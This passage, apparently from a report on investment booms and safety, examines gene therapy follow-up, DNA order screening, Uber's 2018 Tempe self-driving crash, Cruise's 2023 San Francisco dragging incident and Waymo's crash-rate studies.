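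The FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. The company refused at first, then agreed a few days later. Within a week, the agency let it resume shipments for boys who could walk. In November 2025 the FDA limited approval to that group, added its most serious kind of warning about liver failure, and required Sarepta to study about 200 treated patients for at least a year. Sarepta also planned to test whether another immune-suppressing drug, sirolimus, would make treatment safer for boys who cannot walk, with results due in 2026. Because of the deaths, a known danger now blocked sales to part of the market, and the company responded by paying for research on it.

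In the first quarter of 2026 the FDA unexpectedly turned down or delayed several other treatments, according to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Q1 2026 Sector Snapshot* (2026). The agency can refuse a treatment over manufacturing problems or weak evidence of benefit as well as over safety, so attributing these decisions to the Sarepta deaths would require more evidence.

### Fifteen years of follow-up

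The children who developed leukemia in the early retrovirus trials had seemed cured for years. The FDA therefore recommends that developers follow patients for up to 15 years after treatments that insert genes into chromosomes or edit the genome, and for up to five years after most AAV treatments. Under guidance from 2020, doctors examine patients at least once a year for the first five years. For the next ten years, a yearly phone call or questionnaire may be enough, along with blood tests for some treatments.

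Such follow-up does find delayed harms. Skysona, developed by the company Bluebird bio, treats a fatal childhood brain disease by using a virus to insert a gene into blood stem cells. By 2024, seven of the 67 children in its trials had developed blood cancer, about one to eight years after treatment. The FDA knew of the first cases when it approved Skysona in 2022, and restricted its use in 2025 after more appeared.

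A developer has to plan the required follow-up before it can start a trial or get approval, but it does most of it afterward, when the regulator has less influence. A patient who received an edited gene in 2021, at the height of the boom, will need follow-up until 2036, and by then the company may have dropped the treatment or closed.

Large companies can usually keep monitoring trial participants after ending a program. When Pfizer ended its Duchenne gene therapy program in 2024, it still had income from other drugs to pay for this. Bluebird, which investors once valued at about $10 billion, ran short of cash, and two investment firms bought it in 2025 for a small fraction of that amount. The new owners took over its products and became responsible for the follow-up. In Italy, a charity took on this responsibility for Strimvelis, a treatment for an inherited immune disease. One patient had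 developed leukemia after receiving it. The Telethon Foundation took over the treatment in 2023, after Orchard Therapeutics gave it up.

If no buyer or charity appears, hospitals may have to pay for tests themselves, and their results may never be combined. American regulators require the owners of nuclear plants to set aside money for dismantling them, but the FDA does not generally require a similar fund for following patients. Such a fund would protect patients from a bust, but it would raise costs for small companies trying to treat rare diseases.

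### Doses nobody could compare and DNA orders everybody should check

Some safety problems, such as measuring a dose of AAV, are worth solving only if the whole industry shares the solution. Hinderer and colleagues describe an exercise in which 16 laboratories followed standard instructions to measure the same reference sample, and their results varied a hundredfold. If one company reports a death at 100 trillion copies per kilogram, another can't be sure whether its own dose is higher or lower. But a company can sell its product without a common standard, because it can compare its own batches with each other.

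Selling custom DNA could cause a more serious shared harm. Laboratories throughout biology, including those of companies that develop gene therapies, order custom DNA by mail. Almost all orders are harmless, but a few sequences could help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin. Responsible sellers compare each order with sequences from known hazards and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for buying anything worrying. If a seller doesn't do this and someone misuses the DNA, the victims will probably be members of the public with no connection to the sale. Screening costs money and can delay orders, so a careful seller risks losing customers to a less careful one.

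Several large sellers tried to avoid this problem in 2009 by forming the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen orders at their own expense. They had their own reasons to screen, since a disaster could ruin the industry's reputation and bring strict new laws. But sellers outside the group did not have to follow its rules, and American guidance from 2010 was voluntary.

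Governments and donors paid for much of the work on shared tools. From 2017, a research agency of the US intelligence services funded software to recognize dangerous sequences. Donors supported SecureDNA, a nonprofit that offers free screening, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which began in 2024 and maintains free screening software. Free tools most help small sellers that would otherwise have to build their own systems.

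In 2024 the White House also tried to use the government's buying power by requiring scientists with federal grants to order from sellers that screen. In May 2025, just after that rule was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. His order also called for stronger enforcement, but in the meantime sellers were less sure what the government would require.

### Which problems the second boom paid for

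Companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, so nobody can calculate how safety's share of spending changed between the two booms, but the amount almost certainly rose. In the 1990s Wilson's institute left immune samples from the Gelsinger trial unanalyzed, citing a lack of funds and staff. Developers of CRISPR treatments now routinely pay for genome-wide searches for off-target edits before they treat anyone. They do this because of the FDA's demands and with investors' money, which makes off-target detection a good example of crowding in. Public money still paid for much of the work of inventing the search methods.

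The large deletions fit the prediction about surges in a different way. Anyone with a suitable test could have seen them in the laboratory within days, so they were not a delayed harm there. But companies had less reason to fund this research, because no regulator was yet pressing them to look for the deletions and the standard test gave reassuring results. There is no sign that the boom took money away from the research.

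High-dose toxicity fits the prediction less well. It harms a company's own patients within days or months and can stop sales, so companies should have had strong reasons to solve it. They also have a commercial reason to find viruses that work at lower doses, because large quantities are expensive to make. Yet patients were still dying seven years after the 2018 warning. Neglect explains only part of this. The same high doses helped infants who would otherwise have died, and animal tests gave contradictory answers. Investment could not quickly produce an understanding of why one patient's liver failed when another's recovered, and in the meantime it paid for treating many more patients at those doses.

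## Self-driving cars: the race to remove the driver and the Tempe death, 2015 to 2018

Companies test self-driving cars on public streets, among drivers and pedestrians who, unlike people who join a gene therapy trial, have not agreed to take the risk. Until the software can drive safely alone, a person sits behind the wheel to correct its mistakes. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The person behind the wheel had been streaming a television show on her phone. Herzberg died during the first funding boom in self-driving cars, when companies were racing to remove the human driver.

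### Money, researchers and launch dates

Google began developing self-driving cars in 2009, years before most of its later rivals. Investment surged around 2015. Brookings' *Gauging investment in self-driving cars* counts more than 160 deals between August 2014 and June 2017, with announced values totaling nearly $80 billion. Most of the deals came in the last two years of that period, and the pace quickened during 2016.

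That total is a poor guide to how much money reached engineers. More than half of it was the chipmaker Qualcomm's announced $47 billion purchase of NXP, the largest supplier of chips to the car industry, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Investment in Self-Driving Vehicles Near $80 Billion in Past 3 Years* (2017). The next largest deal was Intel's $15.3 billion purchase of Mobileye, which makes camera systems that help drivers avoid collisions. Without those two deals, the total is less than $20 billion. But it also omits much of what companies spent on their own research, because they did not have to disclose it. Among the smaller deals, Ford invested $1 billion in the start-up Argo AI. Uber paid $680 million for Otto, a self-driving truck company that was only months old, according to CBS News.

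Experienced researchers were harder to find than money. In February 2015, Carnegie Mellon University (2015) announced a partnership with Uber for research on mapping, vehicle safety and autonomy. Fortune (2015) reported that within months Uber had hired 40 people from the university's robotics engineering center, which had a staff of just over 100, and had offered some of them hundreds of thousands of dollars. Some of them had won federal grants, and the Tribune-Review reported that the university could lose millions of dollars in research money as a result. Reuters (2016) reported that after more than a year the partners had not worked together on a single project.

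Uber's hiring shows how quickly an investment surge can move researchers out of a university. It is weaker evidence that the surge crowded out safety research, because no published record lists the projects that stopped, and the researchers may have kept working on the same safety problems at Uber.

Companies also set launch dates. In August 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for ride-hailing services by 2021. West (2016), in *Moving forward*, forecast that driverless cars would reach the market by then. Morris (2018), in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, reported that Uber planned to open a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018. Uber hoped to end its heavy losses by no longer paying drivers. Travis Kalanick, its chief executive until June 2017, had said that Uber had to be the first to launch such a service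 to survive, Fortune (2018) reported.

### The race in managers' own words

In 2017 Waymo, which grew out of Google's car project, sued Uber for stealing trade secrets. It accused the engineer Anthony Levandowski of taking about 14,000 documents when he left Google in January 2016 to found Otto. Uber settled for $245 million in February 2018, according to The Truth About Cars' *Freeway Spinouts and Injuries* (2018), but by then the lawsuit had made many private emails and texts public.

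Some internal Google emails show that managers felt Uber was catching up. In February 2015 the head of the car project, Chris Urmson, wrote to Google's founders that "we have stopped playing to win and instead are now playing to minimize downside." Transport Topics' *Google Emails Show Internal Concern Over Losing Driverless Lead* reports that Uber was hiring people Urmson had wanted Google to hire more than a year earlier. After Uber bought Otto in August 2016, another Google manager warned that more engineers might leave for rivals that paid better.

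In January 2016, Levandowski wrote to Larry Page, one of Google's founders, "We don't need redundant brakes & steering," referring to backup systems that take over if the main ones fail. He wanted Google to put its first 1,000 cars on the road as soon as possible and complained that part of the team seemed "afraid to ship." Jeong quotes these messages in *Uber’s former head of self-driving cars put safety second*, along with court testimony from Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, that he and Levandowski had "different points of view on safety."

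In February 2016, two weeks after leaving Google, Levandowski texted Kalanick that he saw self-driving cars as "a race" and that "we need to win." Quartz reports that he then texted about the need "to take all the shortcuts we can find." When a planned partnership between Uber and Google's parent company collapsed that June, he called the competition "a zero sum game," according to Axios' *Uber releases the Travis Kalanick and Anthony Levandowski text messages* (2017).

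These exhibits are good evidence that managers at both companies believed they were in a race, but weak evidence about the Tempe crash. The text about shortcuts concerned strategy in general, and Uber fired Levandowski in May 2017, months before it changed how it supervised its test cars. Managers also responded to the race differently, with Krafcik keeping to a slower approach at Waymo while Levandowski argued for speed.

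### Seeing the road and watching the software

To sell rides without a driver, a company has to make software that can drive alone. The car senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software has to identify each object, predict where it will go, and plan a path around it. Companies could not sell driverless rides until they solved this safety problem, and they gave it most of their attention.

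Until the car can drive alone, the company also has to keep a human supervisor attentive. No customer will ever pay for this work, and it won't be needed after that, so a company in a hurry may see it as a temporary expense.

Uber tracked its progress by measuring how far its cars drove before a human had to step in. In one week of March 2017, the average on one Arizona route was 0.67 miles, according to CityLab (2018). A year later, Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles, while Waymo reported nearly 5,600 miles in California, according to *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018), which drew on company documents. The gap is partly due to differences in how the companies counted interventions. BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* notes that Google's published figures left out thousands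 of interventions a year that it considered routine. Even so, Uber's cars clearly needed close supervision.

People who supervise an automated system tend to monitor it too little and so miss its failures, which psychologists call automation complacency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reviews the research in its report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Researchers had found complacency in aircraft crashes, air traffic control and simulations of industrial plants. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket after its officers had trusted an automated navigation system for more than a day without noticing that it had lost its satellite signal.

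People also miss more failures when failures are rare, so better software makes supervision harder. At an average of 25 miles per hour, someone supervising a car that needs help every 13 miles steps in about twice an hour. If the car needs help only every 5,600 miles, the supervisor waits 224 hours, or 28 eight-hour shifts, and then has a second or two to react. Investment in better software therefore increases the need for work on supervision.

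Google had learned from its own staff that people do not reliably watch the road when a car drives itself. In 2012 it lent employees cars that could drive themselves on highways. The employees had promised to watch the road at all times and knew that a camera was filming them, but one turned around to search the back seat for a laptop while the car was traveling at 65 miles per hour. Google gave up on cars that share the driving with a person and publicly explained why in 2015. In 2017 the NTSB also named overreliance on automation as part of the cause of a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in Florida.

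### Six seconds in Tempe

The car that hit Herzberg was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's sensors and software. It was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour on a lit four-lane road when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. She was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
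| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere at first, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere at first, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere, so the car planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

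The software detected Herzberg early but never predicted that she would cross. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her past positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not determine that she was moving steadily toward the car's lane. Its designers had also not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals it could assign to a pedestrian, even though Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and the company trained its operators to prepare for people who crossed in the wrong place.

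With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an emergency, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard. The delay gave the software time to check for a false alarm and the operator time to take over, although she got no audible warning during it. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so with 0.2 seconds left the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. It hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

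Uber had some reason to worry about false alarms. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in the previous 18 months, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. Needless hard braking would probably have caused more of these rear-end collisions. The rule against braking merely to soften a collision is harder to defend, since by then the software had spent a second checking that the danger was real.

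The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a British research center's track test also found that a standard XC90 would avoid the collision or slow down a lot. Uber made the two systems compatible before it resumed testing that December.

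### One operator and no safety division

The operator looked down toward her phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, or nearly 11 minutes. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her final glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

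Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, who recorded events on a tablet mounted beside the wheel. It told the NTSB that the tablet had simplified recording and that the change let it run more test cars. According to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, the change doubled the miles that a pair of drivers could log, and one driver wrote to the head of the unit, Eric Meyhofer, with concerns. The second person had also been able to spot hazards and remind the first to watch the road, and nobody took over that role.

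Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it still caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It fired nine and retrained the other nine. Managers therefore knew, in the same months that they removed the second person, that operators were getting distracted.

Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people, but it had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. Its head of operations also handled safety, despite lacking experience in safety management. Days before the crash, a manager named Robbie Miller emailed executives to warn of safety problems (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*).

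### What the board blamed

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone." It found that Uber contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing.

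The operator's streaming of a television show can be seen as complacency, even though it looks more like misconduct than a lapse of attention. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, and the board considered long distraction a typical result of such experience. Brad Templeton, a software developer who had once advised Google's car project, put the main blame on Uber's supervision in *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*. He argued that every prototype makes dangerous mistakes, so a developer has to rely on a good operator and good rules for that operator. Poor software also matters because it gives a distracted operator more chances to miss a fatal mistake.

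Arizona required almost nothing of companies that tested with a person in the car. They did not have to apply for permission or explain how they would keep operators attentive. California required a permit, operator training and crash reports, and regulators there had stopped Uber's tests after its cars ran red lights in San Francisco in December 2016. In a company document, Uber praised the Phoenix area's "favorable regulatory environment," according to Dailymotion's *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*. Federal guidance was voluntary, so inattentive operators did not prevent companies from testing in Arizona. However, the NTSB noted that nobody had thoroughly studied whether stricter state rules made testing safer.

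### How much the race explains

The board did not name deadlines, rivals or investment as causes. The case for a link rests on other evidence, which varies widely in strength.

The removal of the second operator is the best-documented part. Uber said the change let it run more cars. People who had been making each car safer moved to producing more test miles, which fits the definition of crowding out. Metal mining companies similarly skimped on precautions that took time away from production when production was most valuable. Uber did not say why it wanted more miles so badly. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) suggests that managers wanted to appear to be making progress. The launch planned for December 2018 makes that plausible, though no published document ties the decision to the launch date or to Waymo's lead.

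Evidence about the braking rules comes mainly from unnamed employees. Slashdot's *At an All-Hands Meeting, Uber CEO Said The Company Deserves Some Fault* summarizes a Business Insider investigation that found engineers were under pressure to make the ride smoother for a year-end demonstration. Boing Boing (2018) quotes a New York Times account that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing the self-driving unit, and that the Arizona team saw his planned visit as a critical chance to show progress. Uber told the NTSB that it delayed braking because of false alarms. Both explanations could be true, since fewer false alarms also make the ride smoother.

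If the team did fear closure, the pressure came from the risk of losing its funding rather than from a windfall. Uber's large losses make it resemble, in some ways, the indebted companies whose workers Cohn and Wardlaw found were injured more often. The boom still mattered because it had created the rivals Uber was trying to catch. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race, a team with a comfortable lead can be more cautious, and Waymo was further ahead and more cautious than Uber. But two companies are too few to test the model, and Waymo also had a richer parent company and several more years of experience.

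Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, offered a simpler explanation in a separate statement. He thought Uber had removed the second person because testing was going so well, which would mean its managers were complacent too. This is hard to accept as the whole explanation, because Uber was struggling to reach 13 miles between interventions, but managers may have become used to frequent minor mistakes that had not yet killed anyone.

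The crash fits the prediction about surges because Uber spent heavily on the software it needed to sell rides and neglected a danger to bystanders. Self-interest alone does not explain the neglect, since a death was also likely to hurt Uber, and this one stopped its road tests in every city for nine months. A shortage of money does not fully explain it either. A second operator in every car was expensive, but the cars already had cameras, and regularly checking the recordings would have cost far less.

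## Self-driving cars after Tempe: safety cases, Cruise and Waymo, 2019 to 2026

Within about a year of the Tempe crash, Uber had built much of the safety organization it had lacked. It hired a head of safety, Nat Beuse, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. It put a second person back in each test car, installed a system that warned operators when they looked away from the road, and removed the one-second delay before emergency braking. It also began to set up a safety management system of the kind airlines had used for years, with a standing routine for finding hazards, making someone responsible for each one, and checking later that the remedy worked.

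Investors still backed Uber's self-driving unit after the death in Tempe. In April 2019 Toyota, the parts maker Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to put $1 billion into the unit, valuing it at $7.25 billion. Most of the safety changes had started before that deal, so the crash and the investigation explain them better than the new money does, though the money probably made them easier to keep.

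### How a safety case works

In July 2019 Uber published an outline for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A company making a safety case has to write down why it believes its product is safe, so that outsiders can look for weaknesses in the argument.

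A simplified example might cover what a driverless car does after it hits something.

1. The developer states a claim: after a collision, the car will not move in a way that injures anyone further.
2. It breaks the claim into parts. The car notices every collision, it can tell whether a person is close to it or underneath it, and it stays still if it can't tell.
3. It attaches evidence to each part, such as track tests with dummies and simulations of thousands of collisions.
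4. An independent assessor looks for gaps and finds that no sensor covers the space under the car. The developer must add a sensor or make the car stay still after every collision with a person.
5. Once the cars are in service, the developer records every time one moves after a collision. A single harmful movement shows that part of the argument was wrong.

In April 2020 Underwriters Laboratories, an American organization that writes product standards, published UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was its main author. UL 4600 gives developers long lists of hazards that they must either address or explain leaving out. It also calls for independent assessment and for measurements that show whether the safety case still holds on the road. It sets no minimum number of test miles and no maximum level of risk.

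A safety case can also become mere paperwork, because its writers know which conclusion they are supposed to reach. A British inquiry found that this had happened with the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The engineers who wrote it had assumed that a plane with decades of service must be safe, and missed the fire hazard. UL 4600 is also voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it, so a company can ignore the dangers to bystanders that it covers and still sell rides.

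### The contraction of 2020 to 2022

Companies missed their launch dates for driverless cars, the pandemic cut demand for ride-hailing, and money became scarce for most of the field. In December 2020 Uber handed its self-driving unit to Aurora, a rival, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Lyft sold its unit to Toyota for $550 million the next year. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had financed, had more than 2,000 employees when it closed in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion.

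None of these companies published how many safety staff it lost, so it is impossible to tell whether safety work shrank faster than other work. Some of Uber's safety work survived the sale. Beuse became head of safety at Aurora, and Aurora's 2021 safety case outline has the same five main claims as Uber's, including that the vehicle drives proficiently and fails safely. University research was more vulnerable. In 2019 Argo promised Carnegie Mellon $15 million over five years for a research center, but Argo shut down before the five years were up.

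In June 2019 Starsky Robotics, a small truck company, drove a truck on a Florida highway with nobody inside, after spending much of the previous two years on safety engineering. It ran out of money within months. In a rare account of how investors treated safety work, its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, wrote that they rewarded new features and could not see the safety work, because they had no way of checking how unlikely an accident had become. He had an incentive to blame investors for his company's failure, and Starsky's technology also had commercial limits. But if his account is right, companies without a wealthy parent company had to choose between the safety work that would let them remove the driver and the demonstrations that would keep them funded.

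### The collision in San Francisco

Cruise and Waymo, which both had wealthy parent companies, survived the contraction and were soon competing on the same streets. Cruise, founded in 2013, had belonged mostly to General Motors (GM) since 2016, and Waymo belonged to Google's parent, Alphabet. In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission let both companies charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

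On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who had entered a crosswalk against a red light. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, and the Nissan drove away. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision and tried to move the car out of traffic. The car moved forward at up to 7.7 miles per hour and dragged her about 20 feet.

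The maneuver was meant to keep the car from causing another crash by stopping in a traffic lane. The software would have allowed the car to travel up to 100 feet. The car stopped early only because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, and the software attributed the difference in wheel speeds to a broken sensor. One of the car's cameras captured her legs throughout, but the software did not track them. She survived with severe injuries. The next month Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

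### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told regulators. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the Public Utilities Commission. According to the report, an engineer told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. that the car had moved after the collision, and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials later that day.

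Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video without commentary. The engineer played it over a home internet connection, and it froze or may have frozen in the meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. In a fourth meeting, police, fire and transport officials saw the video clearly and asked about it.

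NHTSA received the full video that afternoon, but Cruise's written report that day left out the dragging, as did its next report, nine days after the crash. A paralegal had prepared the second report, and nobody had told them to include the dragging. Journalists saw only a clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman, and Cruise's leaders decided not to correct their press statement after learning what happened next. The DMV, which said it had heard about the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24.

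The report blames "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination," an adversarial attitude to regulators and a failure to understand what a regulated company owes them. It describes executives fixated on news stories that wrongly blamed their car for the first impact, when Cruise wanted to expand in the city. At least one employee said the company had abandoned its plan for handling serious accidents because following it took too much manual work. Around midday on October 3, safety and engineering staff asked whether to take the cars off the road. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer said no, so the cars stayed in service with the same software for another three weeks.

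Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators, but it did not interview the regulators and could not determine which video the DMV had seen. Smith, a law professor, adds in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report contains almost nothing about GM's part in the affair, although GM was also the law firm's client, and that many passages in a technical annex are blacked out. Smith thinks that at some point Cruise began misleading the public intentionally. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to more than the law firm had found. It told federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and it agreed to pay $500,000.

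The report does not assess whether Cruise's cars or engineering were safe, because the law firm considered that a job for engineers. It is good evidence of how the company behaved under pressure to expand, but it can't show whether that pressure also led engineers to neglect what a car should do after a crash.

### Job cuts and General Motors' withdrawal

Vogt resigned in November 2023. In December Cruise dismissed nine senior executives and cut about 900 jobs, 24 percent of its staff. Most of those jobs were in commercial operations and corporate functions, because Cruise no longer planned to open in many cities at once. In February 2024 it hired its first chief safety officer. Safety probably made up a larger share of the company's work in these months, even though the company was shrinking.

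The investigators lost some evidence because of the layoffs. Days after the crash, a Cruise employee had interviewed the remote staff in Arizona who monitored the cars, and one of them recalled seeing the car "already pulling over to the side." Quinn Emanuel learned of these witnesses only after the layoffs. One refused to be interviewed and the other did not reply.

In December 2024 GM stopped funding robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, citing growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand. In February 2025 Cruise cut about half of its remaining staff, and the chief safety officer was among those who left. GM kept many of the engineers to work on its driver-assistance system, which needs a person behind the wheel, so their earlier work on how a car with no driver should behave lost its main use.

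### Waymo's money and its crash rates

Waymo raised $3.2 billion in 2020 and $2.5 billion in 2021, while much of the field was contracting. It raised another $5.6 billion in 2024, according to Travolution's *Waymo raises $16 billion to deploy its autonomous taxis* (2026). Its largest round, $16 billion in February 2026, valued the company at $126 billion. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) reports that Alphabet was to supply $13 billion of it, so most of this capital came from Waymo's parent company rather than an open market. Dina's *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* (2026) reports that Waymo took on its first debt in October 2026, borrowing $5 billion at 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate.

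Waymo still depends on that capital. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*).

Waymo has published more about its crashes than any rival. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with a trained operator on board. It also counts collisions that the operator prevented by taking over, but that happened in simulations where the car kept driving itself. Later studies compare cars with nobody at the wheel to human drivers, using the reports of automated-vehicle crashes that NHTSA has required from companies since 2021.

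To compare Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers, researchers first divide the number of Waymo crashes by the miles its driverless cars have covered. They then use police records to estimate how often human drivers crash on similar roads in the same cities. Finally, they raise the human figure because people do not report many of their crashes, while Waymo has to report its own.

| Driverless miles | What the study counted | Reduction compared with human drivers |
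|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Crashes reported to police | 55% |
| 7.1 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims for property damage | 88% |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims for injury | 92% |
| 56.7 million | Crashes with a suspected serious injury | 85% |
| 127 million | Serious-injury crashes | 90% |

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes the studies at 7.1 and 56.7 million miles by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. The insurance figures come from a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, as reported in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The last figure comes from Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026), which announced the $16 billion round.

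The early results were less certain than they look. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had been in about four injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 20. Chance can produce four crashes when the true average is as low as one or as high as ten, so the real reduction could have been anywhere from about 50 to 95 percent. More miles helped, but serious injuries are rarer, and at 56.7 million miles the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction in serious-injury crashes still ran from 39 to 99 percent. Deaths are rarer still. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, but at the national average human drivers would have had only two or three fatal crashes over that distance, too few for a firm comparison.

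Critics can also question the human crash figure. Federal researchers have estimated that roughly a third of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without a correction of that size, the 80 percent reduction would be about 70 percent, which is still large. It is harder to decide which humans to compare the cars with. The average includes drunk and sleepy drivers, so a car that beats it may not be safer than a sober, attentive person. Waymo itself wrote in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that it wanted a benchmark that reflected a nominally safe driver.

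Waymo's employees wrote or helped write these studies, so checks that use other methods are especially important. The insurance study is one, because a claim means someone thought Waymo should pay, not just that one of its cars was in a crash. Waymo also had 86 percent fewer damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than newer human-driven cars with modern safety equipment. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the types of crashes that driverless cars and people have, without using mileage. This can't show who crashes less often, but the pattern fits Waymo's finding that its largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

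Cruise also published a favorable comparison, announcing in September 2023 that its driverless cars had 65 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which used reports to regulators, found that Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than the human benchmark, while Waymo's crashed less often. The study had only about 750,000 driverless miles for Cruise and one million for Waymo, and most of the crashes were minor. As in the nanotechnology dispute, the result depended partly on who counted the crashes and what they compared them with, but the gap between Cruise and Waymo appeared within a single study.

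### Why the two companies fared differently

GM spent more on Cruise than most companies in the field had ever raised, so a lack of money can't explain Cruise's failure. Regulation can't explain it either, because Cruise and Waymo answered to the same agencies in the same city.

Waymo's longer history is a more plausible explanation. Google started its project four years before Cruise existed, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model that lead would make caution easier. Cruise was nevertheless the first to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, in June 2022. That would also fit the model if Cruise got ahead by taking fewer precautions, although no published document shows that it did. GM told investors in 2021 that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. In its annual report for 2022, GM gave the goal of launching services "as soon as possible" but said safety would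 decide the pace.

Chance also mattered. If the Nissan's driver had looked ahead, Cruise's cars might have kept pulling over after collisions for years without hurting anyone, and we can't know how a Waymo car would have behaved in the same position. But Cruise's managers were responsible for leaving the dragging out of their reports. The DMV suspended the permit partly because of the danger and partly because it said Cruise had withheld information. A more open company might have lost months of operation rather than its whole business.

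### Problems that surfaced on the road

Waymo has overlooked hazards despite its better crash record. American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, a rule that any list of driving situations would include. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for one. Waymo updated its software on November 17 and said its cars now handled school buses better than people do. However, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's schools counted five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. Waymo issued a formal recall in December.

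Human backups could still cause errors after Tempe, where Uber had relied on an inattentive person inside the car. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) notes that five human drivers passed the same bus.

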